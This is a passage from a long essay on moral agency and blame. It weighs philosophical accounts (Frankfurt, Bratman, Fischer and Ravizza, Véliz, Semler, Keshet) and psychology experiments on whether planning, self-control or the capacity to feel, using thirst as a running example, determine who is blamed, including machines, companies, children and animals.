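Watson objects that a second-order desire is just one more desire. He asks why it should represent what the person really wants, since an agent could be as indifferent to conflicts among second-order desires as a wanton is to conflicts among first-order ones. He also asks about the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose upbringing might have given them second-order volitions that work perfectly. A Pomona College course handout raises the related possibility that someone might be freer when she acts on a desire she wishes she didn't have. A girl whose family has taught her to be ashamed of wanting an education may be such a case.

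Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) starts from planning over time rather than levels of desire. For Bratman, an intention about the future differs from a desire because it is a commitment. Someone can want to drink tonight and want to drive home, but she cannot sensibly intend both. Once she intends to drive, she has to work out the means, rule out options that conflict with the plan, and not reconsider unless something new comes up. In later work, Bratman uses this account to explain what gives some attitudes the authority to settle where a person stands. A policy about which desires to treat as reasons can have that authority because it connects her actions over months and years.

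Bratman's hard case also involves a drink. Ann likes to have a beer with dinner and read a good book afterwards, and she knows that a second beer would spoil the reading. Before dinner she prefers one beer and the book, but after the first beer she briefly prefers to have the second. If she drops her plan whenever her preference shifts, the plan places no constraint on her. But if she keeps to it against her current preference, it is unclear how this differs from stubbornness. Bratman answers that keeping to the plan can be rational if she will be glad afterwards that she did and would regret giving in. This works for Ann, but it is less helpful for someone who would regret nothing. His answer may also depend on a feeling, since regret is usually felt, although it might be enough for Ann to judge in advance that she will think the second beer a mistake.

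In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person is responsible for an act if the process that led to it, which they call its mechanism, is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. A person acting from such a mechanism recognises reasons, including some moral ones, in a regular and intelligible pattern. She need not act on them reliably, as long as in some possible situation, with the same mechanism, she would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on that reason. She makes the mechanism her own by coming to see herself as the source of what she does and as a fair target for other people's reactions.

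None of this requires that things could have gone differently. Suppose a learner driver steers left, and her instructor, who has a second set of controls, would have forced the car left if she hadn't. The car would have gone left either way, but she steered it there for her own reasons.

Alfred Mele challenged this account with the case of a man so afraid of leaving home that he would not go next door for his daughter's wedding, but who would run out if the house caught fire. His mechanism responds to some reason to leave, so on this account he seems to be responsible for missing the wedding, which is hard to accept. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any. One might add in their defense that panic at a fire sets off a different mechanism, but this defense depends heavily on how one tells mechanisms apart, and nobody has a very good rule for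 that.

Frankfurt would ask whether the thirsty woman who knocked down the old man on her way to the fountain wanted her thirst to move her. Bratman would ask whether she had a plan or policy, such as looking where she runs, that she should have kept to. Fischer and Ravizza would ask whether the process that made her run would have responded to the sight of him. On all three views, her thirst is something she had to manage.

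### An argument for putting planning and self-control first

These accounts suggest an argument that none of their authors gives in quite this form:

1. Blame addresses what an agent could govern.
2. Governing one's conduct takes planning and self-control.
3. A sensation such as thirst supplies a motive but does not govern.
4. So what opens an agent to blame is its planning and self-control, and not its capacity for sensation.

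The claim that agents are blamed for what they could govern fits many ordinary excuses. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, contrasts a person who deliberately deceives someone with one who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The claim also fits the case of a drunk driver who can no longer steer, because he could govern how much he drank. The willing addict is a harder case, because he never had control over his craving, yet Frankfurt would still hold him responsible. One could widen the premise to cover what an agent governed *or endorsed*. The argument would lose little, because the wider premise doesn't mention sensation either.

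Even that may be too narrow. Watson describes loathing an American Nazi he saw in a documentary, though he did not think moral discussion with the man was possible. He noticed a tension in his own thinking, since responsibility seems to require the ability to respond to moral criticism, yet an evil character seems to deserve blame more than anything else does.

The premise about planning and self-control is false if it means that every blameworthy act involves both. A father who slaps his child in a flash of temper has planned nothing. We blame him almost entirely because he could have stopped himself, though he may also have known about his temper and been able to plan around it. Frankfurt also notes that some people are moved by kindness whenever they want to be, without a struggle. The premise must therefore concern abilities that the agent has, whether or not it uses them in a given case.

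Planning and self-control are not enough to make an agent answerable. A chess program can give up its queen to win ten moves later, but that does not make it answerable to anybody. An agent also needs some grasp of right and wrong, which respondents in several of the rating studies grouped with self-control.

The premise about sensation holds up well for thirst. Even if thirst is a command from the body, as Colin Klein thinks, a man who can disobey it is not governed by it. But the premise would be false if it denied all feelings a role in self-government. Leontius's anger at least supported restraint, and a pang of guilt can stop someone halfway through a lie.

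The argument also has a gap. It shows that sensation and self-control do different jobs, but it leaves open whether an agent could do without feeling altogether. Thirst or pain might not govern an agent's actions, yet still belong to a class of states without which the agent would have nothing to govern and no reason to prefer one course to another. Petrol, similarly, does not steer a car, but the car cannot run without it.

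### The objection from caring

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a moral agent needs sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary duplicate of a person with no inner experience. A *moral* zombie would give to charity, keep promises, insult and betray just as people do, but would feel nothing. Véliz argues that we can't make sense of such a creature as a moral agent.

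Véliz considers eight meanings that philosophers have given "autonomy", a list she takes from Nomy Arpaly, and rejects six of them as tests of moral agency. For example, she rejects independence from other people's help because a tornado has it, and authenticity because a person who imitates everyone around her is still answerable for what she does. She argues that the remaining two, self-government and responsiveness to reasons, both depend on feeling.

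Part of Véliz's case is about caring. If a robot offers to carry a stranger's heavy shopping, she argues, the stranger's aching arms are not a reason *for the robot*, which is following an instruction and has no wish to relieve them and no idea what aching arms are like. She follows Hume in holding that belief alone does not move anyone to act morally, and she quotes David Shoemaker's remark that without emotional investment "all options are on an equal footing". On this view, a machine's "values" would be a list of items, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

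Véliz also argues that an agent without feeling could not grasp why harm is bad. People considering an action imagine what it would do to others, and they flinch because they remember what pain is like. Suppose a moral zombie is standing on your foot, and it moves when you tell it that this hurts. She doubts that a zombie that has never felt pain would be responding to the reason you gave.

Blame seems to require some response from the person blamed, most obviously guilt, which a being that feels nothing cannot have. Such a being cannot be punished either. Véliz writes that locking a robot in a cell would be theatre, because losing freedom punishes only those who value it.

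In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma holds that dogs and people both act, but only people can deliberate on reasons. According to Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Himma also claims that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. If that is right, it weakens the argument for putting planning and self-control first, because the kind of planning that matters for blame would occur only in beings with experience.

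Some of the illustrations are now out of date. For example, Véliz wrote that an algorithm can only be programmed, not persuaded with good reasons. People now argue with language models every day, and the models often revise their answers. This doesn't refute her main claim, since a moral zombie would revise its answers too, but it means that the claim has to rest on whether algorithms can feel, with little support from how they behave.

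Véliz also warns that calling algorithms moral agents would let their makers escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful, but it isn't evidence about whether algorithms are moral agents. The warning also relies on the assumption that blaming one party leaves less blame for another. Frankfurt's essay has a counterexample in which two people, each unaware of the other, flick separate switches at the same moment and a light comes on. Each person is fully but not solely responsible for the light.

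### Psychopaths as a test case

Psychopaths seem to offer a test of whether intelligence is enough for moral agency, because many of them reason as well as anyone but show no guilt or remorse. Véliz argues that their case shows it is not enough. She writes that psychopaths can report what other people consider right and wrong but have no moral convictions of their own. She cites Neil Levy, who argued that psychopaths should not count as full moral agents because they do not respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and are not responsible for being the way they are.

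Semler points out that other explanations fit the same facts. Psychopaths may understand morality perfectly well and be *bad* moral agents. They may understand it but lack the motive to act on it. Or they may lack the ability to govern themselves by reasons, since they show a wide range of deficits in rational self-government. If so, the case supports the priority of self-control.

Philosophers have tried to choose between these readings by comparing psychopaths with autistic people. Jeanette Kennett argued that autistic people lack empathy but deliberate about morality, so empathy cannot be necessary. Elisa Aaltola separates *cognitive* empathy (working out what someone feels) from *affective* empathy (feeling it with them). She argues that psychopaths have cognitive empathy and autistic people have affective empathy, and concludes that a moral agent needs the affective kind. The two arguments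 rest on conflicting descriptions of autistic people, so neither settles much until researchers resolve that conflict.

The case does show that bodily sensation doesn't guarantee moral feeling. A psychopath can be hungry, thirsty and in pain. Véliz accepts this, since she holds only that sentience is necessary. She adds that psychopaths who tolerate more pain also tend to be more callous, and suggests that dulled pain may contribute to indifference to other people's pain. But the finding is a correlation, and because it concerns pain, it gives no reason to think that dulled thirst would have a similar effect.

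### Semler's four capacities

Semler imagines that engineers and philosophers are building a robot and can give it any ability except consciousness. She asks whether it could be a moral agent, meaning something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible. Some philosophers already say that companies, such as the one whose crates tripped the old man, are moral agents. But a company contains conscious people, and Semler wants to know whether something with no conscious parts could also be a moral agent. She discusses four capacities that a moral agent needs and argues that none of them requires consciousness.

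On the standard theory of action, an event is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that believing Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and neither does wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard. If Bratman is right that an intention involves having a plan, then it is mostly a matter of fitting means to ends. This is the most secure of Semler's four arguments. Véliz quotes Frankfurt in support of her own view, but his 1971 essay allows that someone can want to do a thing even though the prospect stirs no sensation or emotion in him. However, all these examples come from creatures that feel plenty of other things. A teacher who feels nothing about the marker may still want it because she cares about her pupils.

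*Moral concepts.* Toddlers act, but they lack concepts such as wrongness. For Semler, having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and appropriately, which for moral concepts would include telling moral rules from mere conventions. Pain looks like the difficult concept for an agent without feelings. Semler replies that we apply a third-person concept to other people's pain: they want to avoid it, it changes how they act, and causing it is bad. Raffaele Rodogno disagrees with her, comparing an agent without moral emotions to a blind person who identifies colours with a device and so misses some of what colour words mean. Semler answers that this is no reason to say the blind person lacks the concept of red. That seems right, but it leaves open whether anything without feelings could apply "wrong" correctly in all the odd new cases, which she calls an open empirical question.

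Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into noticing what is morally relevant, treating it as a reason, and being able to change course because of it. Suppose a man's quickest way home would injure a bystander. He might notice this, and even see that it is a moral matter, without counting it as a reason against that route. Or he might count it as a reason but be unable to turn round. Semler calls the ability to change course "regulative control", a term that Fischer and Ravizza reserve for the power to do otherwise. Humans often rely on feelings at every stage, but Semler argues that there are other ways to get the same information and act on it, and that fear or frustration sometimes makes people decide worse.

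Semler disagrees directly with Véliz here, who thinks that an agent must *feel* the pull of a reason to respond to it. Semler asks us to imagine learning that someone had made a long series of flexible and sensible moral decisions without any feeling influencing them. She thinks we would not call this person unresponsive to reasons. She is probably right, but we would be picturing a human being, who has felt things on other occasions.

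Moral understanding takes more than following a rulebook. Semler borrows tests for it from Alison Hills, such as following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving one in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. None of these mentions feeling. She adds that people understand many things they have never felt. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one, and people who have no idea what an octopus's suffering is like can still conclude that harming octopuses is wrong.

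Véliz's answer is that an agent need not have felt every kind of pain but must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Semler admits that everyone in her examples has that much, and that no existing being shows moral understanding without any consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. But she asks why this small core of experience should make the difference if people reason from it to situations unlike any they have known. This is a fair question, which Véliz's paper does not really answer.

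That leaves caring and guilt. On caring, Semler holds that a nonconscious agent could want other people to do well and could be moved to act by that desire. So both philosophers agree that something must make one option matter more than another, but they disagree about whether a desire that nobody feels could do this. I know of no case that would force either of them to concede.

On guilt, Semler concedes that some practices would be pointless, such as praising an agent to make it happy, but she thinks the agent could still deserve praise. Whether this is enough depends on what blame is. If blaming an agent means judging that it acted badly for bad reasons, an agent incapable of guilt can be blamed. Peter Strawson instead traced responsibility to attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, which belong to ordinary personal relationships. Watson also suspects that blame is more than believing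 that someone voluntarily did what he shouldn't. Semler acknowledges that she will not convince people who think emotion is central to responsibility.

### Planning machines and sampling machines

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung sets moral agency aside and asks how artificial systems can differ as agents. He describes five dimensions: pursuing goals, autonomy, affecting the world directly, planning, and acting for reasons. His "autonomy" is close to the engineering sense, though a high score also requires learning. He defines all five without reference to consciousness, but leaves open whether a being without consciousness could score highly on all of them.

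Dung treats planning and acting for reasons as separate dimensions, which bears on the premise that governing oneself takes planning. To score even minimally on planning, a system must have *learned* that a step can be worth taking for what it makes possible later. He thinks scrub jays meet this condition, as do systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Acting for reasons is more demanding. He proposes that a system does so if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or reject them. A delivery robot could plan very well without doing any of this.

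The list omits self-control. Dung comes closest to including it when he says that a good long-term planner gives up lesser short-term goals for distant ones. This describes a robot that passes one charging point to reach a better one, but not a robot that abandons its delivery because a child has fallen in the road. The ability to abandon a goal for that kind of reason matters more for blame.

Keshet denies that language models are moral agents. He argues that responsibility requires an agent that can undertake commitments, which means treating its actions as its own and answering for them. Such an agent needs states that mean something *to it*, and he thinks language models lack them. In his view, a language model can malfunction, like a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature, but it can't make a mistake the way a person does who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't.

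His title refers to how these models produce text. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers, which may look like choosing between alternatives. Keshet replies that randomness does not amount to authorship, and he is surely right. But it isn't evidence against choice, because if a user removes the randomness by setting the program to always take the most probable token, it is just as hard to tell whether the model chooses anything.

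His argument therefore depends on his claims about meaning and commitment, and part of his support for them is out of date. He describes models as trained to predict the next token, with no sampling during training. This is true of the first stage, but developers then commonly train models by reinforcement learning on answers the models have sampled, and Dung expects reinforcement learning to make models sensitive to what a step makes possible later. This undercuts the inference that models cannot plan because they are trained to predict text, though it doesn't show that a model can commit itself to anything.

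Keshet also writes that a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. One could test whether models lack this capacity by showing a model both answers and seeing whether it settles on a position and sticks to it.

Keshet and Véliz both exclude current machines, but a machine could meet one requirement without meeting the other. If engineers built a robot that really felt thirst, it would have begun to meet Véliz's requirement. By Keshet's standard, it would be no closer to being answerable unless it could also make a commitment and hold itself to it.

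### What follows for thirst

Even if Véliz is right that a moral agent must be able to feel, her reasons do not single out thirst. An agent may need some states that feel better than others in order to care about anything, and it may need to have felt something bad to grasp why harm is bad. Thirst is usually unpleasant, so it could provide that experience, but so could grief or loneliness. Guilt is an emotion that a being might conceivably have without any bodily needs.

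Véliz suspects that feeling depends on having a biological body, with a heart that races and skin that sweats. If so, any being capable of guilt might also be capable of bodily sensations such as thirst. But thirst would still not be part of what we hold against someone when we blame them, because the link would only concern how feelings arise.

Human cases support the same conclusion. Suppose a prison guard with adipsia, who has never felt thirsty, leaves a prisoner without water for two days. Never having felt thirst would not excuse her, because she has felt pain and fear, knows what going without water does to people, and could have given the prisoner water.

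## Studies of blame for people, animals and organisations

The guard who has never felt thirsty is a philosopher's case about whom we ought to blame, whereas psychologists have studied whom people blame and how they decide. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes one of the most detailed accounts, the Path Model of Blame, in which an observer settles a series of questions more or less in order.

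### The Path Model, step by step

An observer first has to notice that something has broken a norm, and can do so with little feeling. Malle and colleagues cite studies in which even psychopaths could recognise moral violations and tell different kinds apart.

The observer then looks for an agent who caused the event. If there isn't one, as when hail ruins a crop, he may be angry or sad but has nobody to blame. The norm must also apply to the agent, who must be able to understand and remember norms and adjust its behaviour to them "through intentional control". Observers withhold or greatly reduce blame when an agent lacks these abilities, as infants and people with some mental illnesses do. Self-control therefore matters before the observer considers whether the act was intentional.

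Most adults think an intentional act involves a desire, a belief, an intention, the skill to carry it out and awareness of doing so. This requires only minimal planning, because someone can form an intention a moment before acting on it.

As in Malle's later review, people next consider the agent's reasons if the act was intentional, or whether the agent had an obligation and the capacity to prevent the outcome if it was not. Self-defence can remove most of the blame for hurting someone, while a selfish or vengeful motive adds to it.

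Planning probably matters most for capacity, which includes foresight. Self-control can matter too. Malle and colleagues describe research in which people did not blame someone for obesity caused by an uncontrollable medical condition. If changing his diet would have helped, people may blame him for not doing so, and keeping to a diet takes self-control.

The model has an awkward gap. Observers consider capacity only for unintended events, so they don't consider it for a man who means to snatch a drink but cannot stop himself. Under the model, they can still excuse him, but only because he fails the earlier requirement of intentional control, or because they count the snatch as less than fully intentional.

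To test the order of the questions, Malle and colleagues had participants read about bad events and let them ask for whatever else they wanted to know. Participants asked mainly about causes at first, then about intention once they knew that an agent was involved, and then about reasons once they knew that the act was intentional. When the event was unintended, they often asked about prevention, but also about background details and other people's involvement. When the experimenters offered pieces of information instead, participants' preferences followed the same order, even with only two seconds to accept or refuse.

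In the other set, participants read sentences such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to describe an accident, and rated how much Eric was to blame. Some then learned that Eric had a reason, so they had to reconsider whether he had done it on purpose. They took longer to revise their ratings than participants who learned whether he could have prevented the injury.

This is good evidence that people keep track of intention, reasons and prevention separately, but weaker evidence about planning and self-control as lasting abilities. The experimenters varied what observers knew about an event, not what kind of agent caused it.

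### One broken wrist, three agents

The example of the old man at the drinking fountain can show where each ability affects moral judgment. Suppose three women run into him on different days, and he breaks his wrist each time.

The first woman has a brain injury that leaves her unable to think ahead. She sees the fountain and runs, and cannot work out that the man walking towards it will be in her way. She did not mean to hit him, so an observer would consider whether she should and could have prevented it. Like anyone, she should have avoided him, but she could not foresee the collision, so the model predicts little blame. The observer might then look for somebody else to blame, such as a carer. Similarly, Malle and colleagues expect people to look quickly for the owner when a dog bites a child in a park.

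The second woman sees what is about to happen and wishes it wouldn't, but once she has seen water she cannot hold herself back. Her case falls into the gap in the model. If the observer decides that she knowingly ran into him and then considers her reasons, the observer will judge her harshly, since wanting a drink is a poor reason for breaking someone's wrist. The requirement that an agent be able to adjust its behaviour to norms protects her from this judgment. The observer may still blame her for an earlier choice, such as going to a crowded park when she knew what might happen.

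The third woman has never felt thirsty. She is running because her phone reminded her to drink, and she isn't looking where she is going, though she could have looked or slowed down. Her lack of thirst doesn't change any of the observer's answers, so the model predicts as much blame for her as for any other careless runner.

Thirst can still change how observers judge someone who feels it. Suppose a fourth woman, lost in the desert for two days, pushes the man aside to reach the only water. An observer may accept her need as a good reason for an intentional act, at least if she pushed no harder than necessary. Or the observer may excuse her because extreme thirst left her unable to control herself. Either way, extreme thirst reduces the blame she would otherwise deserve. If thirst were a condition for blame, an agent without it would escape blame. The third woman feels no thirst and doesn't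 escape blame, and in the desert she couldn't cite thirst in her defence.

These verdicts are predictions from the model, and an experiment could prove them wrong. The closest tests so far are experiments that changed an agent's ability to choose.

### The ability to choose and belief in free will

Monroe, Dillon and Malle ran two such experiments, which Brown University (2014) describes in a news release. In the first, 197 online volunteers each read about one of five agents: an ordinary human, a weak-willed ("akratic") human who could not use his thoughts to control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an artificial intelligence in a human body, and an advanced robot. The volunteers rated how much blame the agent deserved for each of seven transgressions of varying seriousness. They then judged its capacities, including whether it could choose and form intentions,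 and whether it had a soul.

The volunteers blamed the ordinary human and the cyborg the most, and the weak-willed human and the robot the least. They generally said that the weak-willed human had a soul and the cyborg did not, so having a soul made little difference to blame.

The second experiment, with 124 new volunteers, used four agents to cover every combination of the two factors:

| | Able to choose | Unable to choose |
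|---|---|---|
| Has a soul | Ordinary human | Weak-willed human |
| Has no soul | Cyborg | Robot |

Although 68% of these volunteers believed in souls, an agent's ability to choose and form intentions again predicted blame, and having a soul did not. Monroe's *Free will without metaphysics* (In-Mind) reports that the amount of choice people saw in an agent accounted for 52% of the variation in blame, while whether they thought it had a soul or was an uncaused cause accounted for none.

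The weak-willed man is the most informative case about sensation. His description does not suggest that he cannot feel hunger, thirst or pain, yet he was in the low-blame group with the robot. If he can feel these, being able to feel is not enough to attract much blame. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of planning from that of restraint, because a man whose thoughts do not control his actions can neither carry out a plan nor hold back an impulse.

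The robot's low score is harder to interpret. The robot could not choose, but most people would also assume that it could not feel, and either could explain the score. Testing which one does would require an agent that can choose but not feel, and the cyborg does not qualify because it has a human brain. The distinction matters because people may treat feeling as part of free will. *Children's Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will* (Flanagan and Kushnir, 2022) cites research in which people attributed more free will to agents with conscious experiences such as pain and emotion, as well as to agents that could plan and control themselves.

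Another possibility is that people blame agents because they believe in free will generally, and that the ability to choose matters only as a sign of it. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, tested this in four studies. In the first, 1,080 online participants rewrote 15 statements in their own words. Some got neutral facts about science, and others got claims such as that brain activity determines all behaviour. The second group agreed less with "I have free will" (67 on a 100-point scale, against 83). But they blamed and punished a worker who had stolen 80 cents from another worker just as much as the first group did, and were no more likely to steal when they had the chance.

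The second study tested six challenges to free will on 275 people at a public beach in Rhode Island. None changed how much participants blamed a wrongdoer. Across all conditions, 92% were certain that the wrongdoer had the capacity for choice, which may explain why the challenges had no effect. People can apparently agree that brains determine behaviour and still think a particular wrongdoer could have chosen otherwise.

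In the third study, Monroe and colleagues varied both belief in free will and whether the agent had a choice. They showed 191 students a video in which a woman ended up with $10 of her partner's money. In one version she chose how much to steal, and in the other a die roll decided the amount. Whether she had chosen accounted for 27% of the variation in blame, whereas the attempt to weaken belief in free will accounted for about 1%, which could easily be chance.

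Because the researchers assigned students to the two videos at random, this shows that choice causes blame. But "choice" here means the opportunity to decide on one occasion. The woman with the die could presumably plan and restrain herself as well as the other. One might also say that she hadn't really stolen anything.

The fourth study comes closer to testing an impaired ability. It used stories about an assault in which something weakened the attacker's free will slightly, moderately, strongly or not at all. One group of 55 people rated his free will from 6.6 out of 7 in the unimpaired version down to 4.5 in the strongly impaired one. Another 282 people then judged how much blame he deserved and whether he had the capacity for choice. Both judgments changed with the impairment, and accounting for perceived choice removed much of the link between impairment and blame.

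The researchers controlled only the impairment, and the same people rated both perceived choice and blame. The results therefore fit the usual reading, that impairment reduces blame by reducing perceived choice, but blame could also influence perceived choice. *Are Morally Good Actions Ever Free?* describes one way this could happen: outrage at a harmful act makes people want to punish it, and seeing the act as free helps justify the punishment. Since each story had a different impairment, participants may also simply have felt sorrier for some attackers than for others.

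*Ordinary people think free will is a lack of constraint* reports four experiments in which participants rated a person's free will as high unless something impaired that person's mental ability to choose or the situation restricted what that person could do. A minority thought that lacking a soul reduced free will, but only because they thought it reduced the ability to choose.

### Companies: plans without feelings

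Companies seem to be agents that choose but do not feel. They adopt strategies, break promises and change course when a court orders them to, and people blame them for what they do. In *Moral Typecasting*, Gray and Wegner (2009) observe, citing work by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, that people attribute moral agency to groups such as corporations, though only in limited ways.

Knobe and Prinz (2008), in *Intuitions about Consciousness*, had people rate how natural or odd sentences about an invented company sounded. People found it natural to say that Acme Corporation intends to release a product or wants to change its image, but odd to say that it is in excruciating pain or experiencing great joy. They also found it much more natural to say that Acme *regrets* a decision than that it is *feeling regret*, and that it is *upset* about a ruling than that it is *feeling upset*.

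The regret example is relevant to Véliz and Semler's disagreement over guilt. If people accept that a company can regret what it did without feeling anything, they may not think that responding properly to blame always requires a feeling. But this is an inference from how sentences sound, and it does not show that unfelt regret would satisfy someone the company had injured.

Some of the contrast may come from the wording. In *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, Adam Arico (2010) pointed out that the natural-sounding sentences often said what the mental state was about, while the odd-sounding ones did not. He found that sentences attributing feelings to a company sounded more acceptable when they gave some context. Culture also matters, as *What Does the Nation of China Think about Phenomenal States?* (Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian, 2010) found people in Hong Kong more willing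 than Americans to attribute feelings to groups.

A more serious objection is that people who blame a company may be blaming its members. Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013) argue in *Thinking Things and Feeling Things* that people often understand a sentence about a group's mental states as a sentence about its members. When the old man blames the company for stacking crates across the pavement, he may be blaming the manager who wanted to save loading time, and the manager can feel thirst, pain and guilt. Malle and colleagues note that people higher in a hierarchy get more blame for bad outcomes because observers think they had a stronger duty to prevent them. Blaming a manager in this way would be easy to mistake for blaming an organisation without feelings.

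Rai and Diermeier (2015), in *Corporations are Cyborgs*, found that people were angry at companies that did wrong but had little sympathy for companies that were wronged. This fits the idea that people see companies as able to think but not to feel. Anger differs from blame, however. Someone can be angry about the weather, and Malle and colleagues stress that people may be angry without being able to give a reason, whereas blame requires one.

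The findings on companies therefore make it likely that people will blame an agent they think has no bodily sensations. They are much weaker evidence that people would blame an agent with no feeling in any part of it. Testing that would require a group decision that no particular member had made, and separate questions about blame for the group and for its members.

### Children and animals: feelings with little blame

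Children and animals are the opposite case, because people think they feel a great deal but blame them little. Gray and Wegner stopped 69 people in places such as dining halls and train stations and showed them pictures of Sam and Roger, each of whom was either five or 25 years old. Sam pushes a tray of glasses off a table, and a shard cuts Roger's leg. People held Sam less responsible if he was five rather than 25, and they thought a five-year-old Roger felt more pain.

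They also thought that the five-year-old Sam had acted less intentionally. On the Path Model, this alone would reduce his blame, before an observer considered whether he knew that glasses shatter or could stop himself from pushing. The comparison changes all of these things along with his apparent sensitivity to pain. Gray and Wegner also mention earlier research in which adults judging children's wrongdoing gave more weight to the damage than to what the child had intended. So some of the difference may come from how adults judge children, not only from what they think children can do.

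In a second study, 60 people judged two grown men. Chris was an ordinary adult, while Matthew had a severe intellectual disability and the mental functioning of an eight-year-old. Each killed a man and stole a painting on the orders of a mafia boss, and defused a bomb and rescued hostages on the orders of a police sergeant. Participants gave Chris an average of 5.5 out of 7 for responsibility and intention combined, and Matthew 4.3. They also thought that Matthew could feel more pain and pleasure than Chris, although his description mentions neither.

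This comparison is better than the one with children because both men are adults who do the same things. It still cannot isolate the effect of self-control, because an observer may think that Matthew resists pressure less well, but also that he doesn't understand what killing means or is easier for a criminal to deceive.

Animals differ from adult humans in even more ways. In the 2007 survey, people rated the dog and the chimpanzee high in experience but low in agency, the factor more closely tied to deserving punishment. But a dog also cannot learn why hurting people is wrong, nobody can argue with it, and people can usually blame its owner instead. If blame is partly a way of getting others to behave better, as Malle and colleagues think, people might not blame a dog even if it had excellent self-control. For example, a guide dog that has learned to ignore food on the pavement has more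 restraint than many people, but we probably wouldn't blame it for snatching a sandwich as we would blame a colleague.

Like the weak-willed man, children and animals show that being able to feel is not enough to attract much blame, but these cases do not show which of the abilities they lack explains why they receive little blame.

### Moral typecasting: when suffering lowers blame

Gray and Wegner think that seeing someone as able to feel can lead people to blame them less. In their theory of moral typecasting, people tend to see someone as either a moral agent or a moral patient, but not both. *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) gives the underlying idea that people understand morality through a template of two minds, one that acts intentionally and one that suffers. Someone who seems very sensitive to pain should then seem less responsible for wrongdoing,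 even if they are otherwise the same.

One of their studies tests this. Seventy-eight people read about Michael and Jeffrey, two similar men who had stolen a car together. Michael was genetically more sensitive to pain. Participants rated which man should be held more responsible, from 1 (definitely Michael) to 7 (definitely Jeffrey). The average was 4.41, so people held Jeffrey, who felt less pain, slightly more responsible. The difference was statistically reliable, but most people must have answered near the midpoint of 4, which meant they could not decide.

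This is the most direct evidence in these studies about sensation itself, since sensitivity to pain was the only difference described in the story. It goes against the idea that people need to see an agent as sensitive before they will blame it, at least when the agent is human. But both Michael and Jeffrey could feel pain, so the study compares degrees of sensitivity and doesn't test what happens when sensation is absent. Participants may also have assumed other differences, for example that a man who barely feels pain is tougher and so more likely to have led the theft.

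The effect seems to run the other way too. When Jeffrey took the lead in firing a colleague and introducing polluting policies, people blamed him more than Michael but thought he would feel less pain from spilled coffee. They also expected him to feel less pain when he had led a protest against such policies. In a separate study, participants judged 14 people, including Hitler, the Dalai Lama, an orphan and a high-school teacher. The more blame or praise a person deserved, the less participants tended to expect that person to suffer from stepping on glass (a correlation of −0.67).

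In 2011 the pair compared two possible ways of escaping blame. Across three experiments, wrongdoers with a history of good deeds received as much blame as anyone else or more, while those with a history of suffering received less, even when the suffering was long past and unrelated to the offence. Outside the laboratory, people accused of crimes sometimes present themselves as the real victims, which Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues (2026) call "victim framing".

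Victims might also get less blame for other reasons. PsyPost's *Victims are perceived as more morally virtuous than non-victims, study finds* reports 17 studies in which people judged victims of wrongdoing to be more virtuous than others who had behaved identically. An observer may therefore blame a victim less because she seems a better person, without thinking her any less capable of planning or self-control. Sympathy would also reduce blame.

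Many Labs 2 (2018), a project that repeated well-known studies with large samples, retested part of Gray and Wegner's work and found that people hold an adult more responsible for harming a baby than a baby for harming an adult. The effect was slightly larger than in the original study (0.95 standard deviations, against 0.80). The Path Model also predicts this, because a baby can neither understand a norm nor foresee an injury, so the result gives typecasting no particular support. In *A Registered Replication Report for the moral typecasting effect*, Xiao planned larger direct replications of several of the studies and criticised the originals for using samples that were too small and measuring responses with a single rating item.

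*Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* reports six studies in which people attributed less agency to those who did harm, even after the analysis allowed for how likeable they seemed. This contradicts the prediction that people typecast wrongdoers as agents and so credit them with more rationality and self-control. Because doing something blameworthy can lower the agency that people then see in someone, a survey that measures perceived agency and blame at the same time will mix this effect with the effect of perceived agency on blame.

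Suffering does not always protect a victim from blame. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, point to cases that may be exceptions to standard models of blame. Typecasting does not easily explain these cases, because someone who has been raped is plainly a moral patient. The Path Model can explain at least some of this blame. Malle and colleagues describe a study in which people who concentrated on what a rape victim might have done differently thought the assault more preventable and blamed her more. Their judgment changed with how much control they imagined she had, though her pain was never in doubt. The study shows how people come to blame a victim, but it does not justify that blame.

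## Experiments that vary how much planning and control a machine seems to have

Children, dogs and companies differ from an ordinary adult in many ways at once, but an experimenter can describe an accident caused by a fictional machine to several groups of people and change only a few words about the machine's mind for each group.

### Four versions of a machine called Alice

*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) varied how much agency and experience a machine seemed to have, using a character called Alice. One group of British participants judged a human Alice. Four other groups judged a machine whose description made it seem high or low in agency and high or low in experience, with one group for each combination. The analysis used 625 of the 719 people recruited, excluding those who failed an attention check or gave the same answer to every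 question.

After rating Alice's mental abilities, participants judged her conduct in nine scenarios. In one, she is delivering groceries when she swerves to avoid a falling tree and seriously injures a pedestrian. In others, she digs through a hidden grave with an excavator, plagiarises song lyrics, gives women smaller pay rises than men, or risks a whole town on an evacuation that fails. Participants rated how wrong, harmful and intentional each action was, but not how much blame Alice deserved.

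The analysis looked at how people combine harm and intention when they judge wrongness. With all three ratings running from 0 to 1, the formula is:

wrongness = constant + a × harm + b × intention + c × harm × intention

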